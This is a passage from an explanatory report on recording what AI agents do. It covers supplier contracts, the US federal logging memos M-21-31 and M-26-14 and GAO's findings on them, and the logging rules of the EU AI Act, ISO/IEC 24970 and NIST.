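The company also has to decide who may read prompts and results. Developers could have unrestricted access to test runs, but someone outside the development and security teams, such as a privacy officer, should approve requests for content from production runs. Storage administrators don't need to read the content.

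An agent without an owner is the hardest case. Its developer may have left, or an employee may have built it without telling anyone. The company can hold the owner of the agent's account responsible, since that person can cut off its access. If nobody takes ownership of the agent within, say, two weeks, the identity team disables the account. If other software shares the account, a named executive has to decide whether stopping the agent is worth interrupting that software.

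### What a customer can require of a supplier

None of these teams can add a field to a product that another company runs. When the sales agent posts to the chat service, the customer can record the call at its own gateway, but it can't see what the service did next unless the supplier exports that information.

Contract terms can determine what a customer sees. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says a US federal agency noticed suspicious activity in its Microsoft 365 audit logs in July 2023. At the time, access to some of Microsoft's logs depended on the customer's licence. According to CISA, Microsoft announced that year that public bodies with its standard audit product would get expanded logs whatever their licence. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that a handful of agencies piloted the expanded logs in 2024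 and that all agencies later got them. Most customers have less influence over Microsoft than the US government does.

A smaller customer has the most influence before it signs. For a hosted agent, the contract could specify:

- the core identifiers in every exported event, including the customer's own delegation ID
- delivery to the customer's collector within a set number of minutes
- how long the supplier keeps events if the export fails
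- 60 days' notice before a field's name or meaning changes
- a test task whose correct record both sides know in advance

The test is especially important, because a supplier can promise a field that its product can't produce.

Procurement rules apply the same terms to every purchase, so nobody has to renegotiate them. A 2021 US memo required federal agencies to publish the log structure of software they built or had contractors build for them. That software also had to give each event a unique ID. The memo didn't cover ordinary commercial products. Private buyers are also starting to make demands. In Forrester's poll, 40% of vendors reported active customer requests for an agent control plane, a product for governing agents from different suppliers. But a company can buy such a product without settling what its suppliers' records contain.

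A platform can enforce its requirements automatically, without anyone having to monitor a contract. Microsoft's Agent 365, for example, rejects telemetry with a mismatched agent ID, so a supplier that wants its agent to appear there has to send the correct ID. The disadvantage is that the platform's owner chooses the fields and can change them.

For most companies, standard purchasing terms are the best place to start, because they can require delegation IDs, which Agent 365's checks don't cover. Platform checks are more dependable for the few fields they cover.

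### The US federal logging mandate

The 2021 memo M-21-31 is a useful precedent for retrofitting records across large organisations. It followed the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached federal networks through a supplier's software. The memo, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), set deadlines for agencies to reach three levels of logging. Young was then acting director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

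| Tier | What the agency had to log | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (has not fully met tier 1) | None |
| 1 | Everything in the most important category | August 2022 |
| 2 | Categories of intermediate importance as well | February 2023 |
| 3 | Every required category | August 2023 |

M-21-31 prescribed part of a format but didn't impose a single schema. Agencies had to write timestamps in a set format, down to the millisecond, and convert any others before storing the records. The memo also listed minimum contents, such as a session ID, network addresses and, "where appropriate", the user's name.

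The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 23 civilian agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that three had reached tier 3 by August 2023, three were at tier 1 and 17 were still at tier 0. An agency stayed at tier 0 if even one component missed a basic requirement, so the 17 may still have had many good logs.

#### Reasons for the delay

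Agencies told GAO about three main obstacles to preparing for cyber incidents: too few staff, technical difficulties with logging, and limits on sharing information about threats. GAO also points out that an agency may need to buy more storage to improve its logs.

Only the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration met the deadline. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work begun before the memo, according to FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards*. This is modest support for starting early. Officials at agencies in the lower tiers didn't expect to comply soon, according to National Academies slides on GAO's findings.

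The same agencies made faster progress with endpoint detection software, which monitors individual computers. By August 2023, all 23 had begun to install it and 16 had covered at least 80% of their devices. One likely reason is that an agency can buy this software and install it centrally, whereas better logs require changes to many systems with different owners. If so, a gateway would probably also be easier to introduce than changes to each agent's code.

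#### The replacement in 2026

In May 2026, nearly three years after the deadline, all 19 of GAO's recommendations on logging were still open. OMB then withdrew M-21-31 on 22 May. In the replacement memo, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB director Vought (2026) credited M-21-31 with improving agencies' basic capabilities but concluded that most agencies had found some requirements unworkable or too expensive, especially storing huge amounts of data with no clear use.

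| | M-21-31 (2021) | M-26-14 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | A minimum list of fields | Questions that the logs must help to answer |
| Timestamps | One fixed format | Accurate and consistent, in any format |
| Retention | 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage, for designated logs | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |
| Measure of progress | One tier for the whole agency | The share of systems at each level |

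The older retention periods come from a legal analysis, Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* (2026). The newer ones are not entirely consistent, because the memo's baseline is six months of searchable logs but its maturity model sets only three months at the "Advanced" level, the highest level that has a deadline.

Percentages show partial progress, but they can be misread. At the Advanced level, an inventory must contain 90% of a system's assets, and logs must cover 90% of the assets in the inventory. A system could therefore qualify with logs for only 81% of its assets (0.9 × 0.9).

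CISA published the technical guidance for the new memo in August, as Edwards (2026) reported. Agencies' plans were due in November, and the agencies have until mid-2027 to reach the Advanced level. GAO says it will update its recommendations once it confirms what each agency has done under the new rules. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticised OMB for withdrawing the old memo before the guidance was ready. He warned in CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) that agencies could go six months or more with little reason to budget for logging.

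The guidance supports keeping complete records outside the SIEM. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), CISA warns that putting everything into one analytics platform becomes expensive as volume grows, and that details can be lost if only the processed copy is kept. CISA also treats the output of AI analysis tools as derived data, which agencies should keep linked to the original record. A company could apply the same rule to a delegation that software has inferred.

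### Where the comparison with agents fails

OMB could give every civilian agency the same instructions and deadlines. A company has that authority over its own developers but not over its suppliers, so in this respect the federal task was easier. Agencies also had established event types to collect, such as logins and database queries, whereas a company that wants to record delegations has to define them first.

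In other ways the federal task was much harder, because it covered networks, servers and ordinary applications, many of them old. Adding a few identifiers to agents' tool calls is a smaller job, especially if the calls already pass through a gateway. The federal result, in which only three of 23 agencies met the deadline, therefore does not predict how many companies would succeed.

Federal inventories also suit equipment that lasts for years. M-26-14 requires daily updates at the Advanced level, which would probably miss a short-lived sub-agent like `year-comparer`. A company could instead register the code that creates sub-agents and have the runtime record each one.

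An agency could also satisfy the new memo, M-26-14, without being able to identify an AI agent. The logs must help determine "the identity used for performing operations", and in the sales task that could be `svc-analytics` or `reporting_ro`. The memo discusses AI as a tool for attackers and for people who analyse logs, but sets no separate requirements for recording what agents do.

### What public bodies require for AI systems

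Laws and standards written specifically for AI don't yet fill this gap:

| | Requires records? | Prescribes a format? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | Law, with duties from December 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Only where a law or contract makes it binding | It includes an information model | Final draft in June 2026 |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | No | No | Launched in February 2026 |

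#### The EU AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. An agent that only summarises sales would probably not qualify. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.

Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period. Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. If a recruitment agent runs entirely on a supplier's servers, the customer may have few logs to keep and would need a contract to obtain the rest.

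The Act generally doesn't specify which fields logs must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Lawmakers could require a delegation ID in the same way, but so far they haven't.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

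#### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart

ISO/IEC 24970 is a draft international standard for logging in AI systems. CEN/CLC/JTC 21's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a project entry from the European committee for AI standards, describes it as a set of common capabilities and requirements with a supporting information model. An information model defines what a record contains and how its parts relate. Two products can follow the same model and still use different field names, so their records may still need conversion.

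Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the standard had reached its final draft but wasn't finished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project, also lists a final draft. Readers can check ISO's website to see whether the standard has since been published.

The same European committee is developing a separate logging standard, prEN 18229-1, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Smith connects both standards to Article 12. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, according to CEN/CLC/JTC 21's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The committee's 2025 entry for ISO/IEC 24970 lists 14 June 2027 for the European edition. If those dates hold, suppliers will have about six months between the final texts and the first logging duties. Most federal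 agencies found the two years they had too short, so suppliers that wait for the final standards are taking a considerable risk.

#### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. According to Forrester, it aims to support industry-led agent standards, encourage open-source protocols, and advance research on agent security and identity. The initiative coordinates this work and doesn't require anyone to keep records or use a particular format. NIST's site should have any later guidance or change in the initiative's status.

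NIST's work can still become binding on federal agencies when OMB refers to it. In M-26-14, for example, OMB uses a NIST standard to define which systems are "high impact". Guidance on agents' records could become binding on agencies in the same way, and then on their suppliers through contracts, but this can be slow. In 2021, OMB instructed NIST in M-21-31 to include the new logging requirements in the next revision of its log management guide. According to the analysis on Mondaq, that guide hasn't had a meaningful update in two decades.
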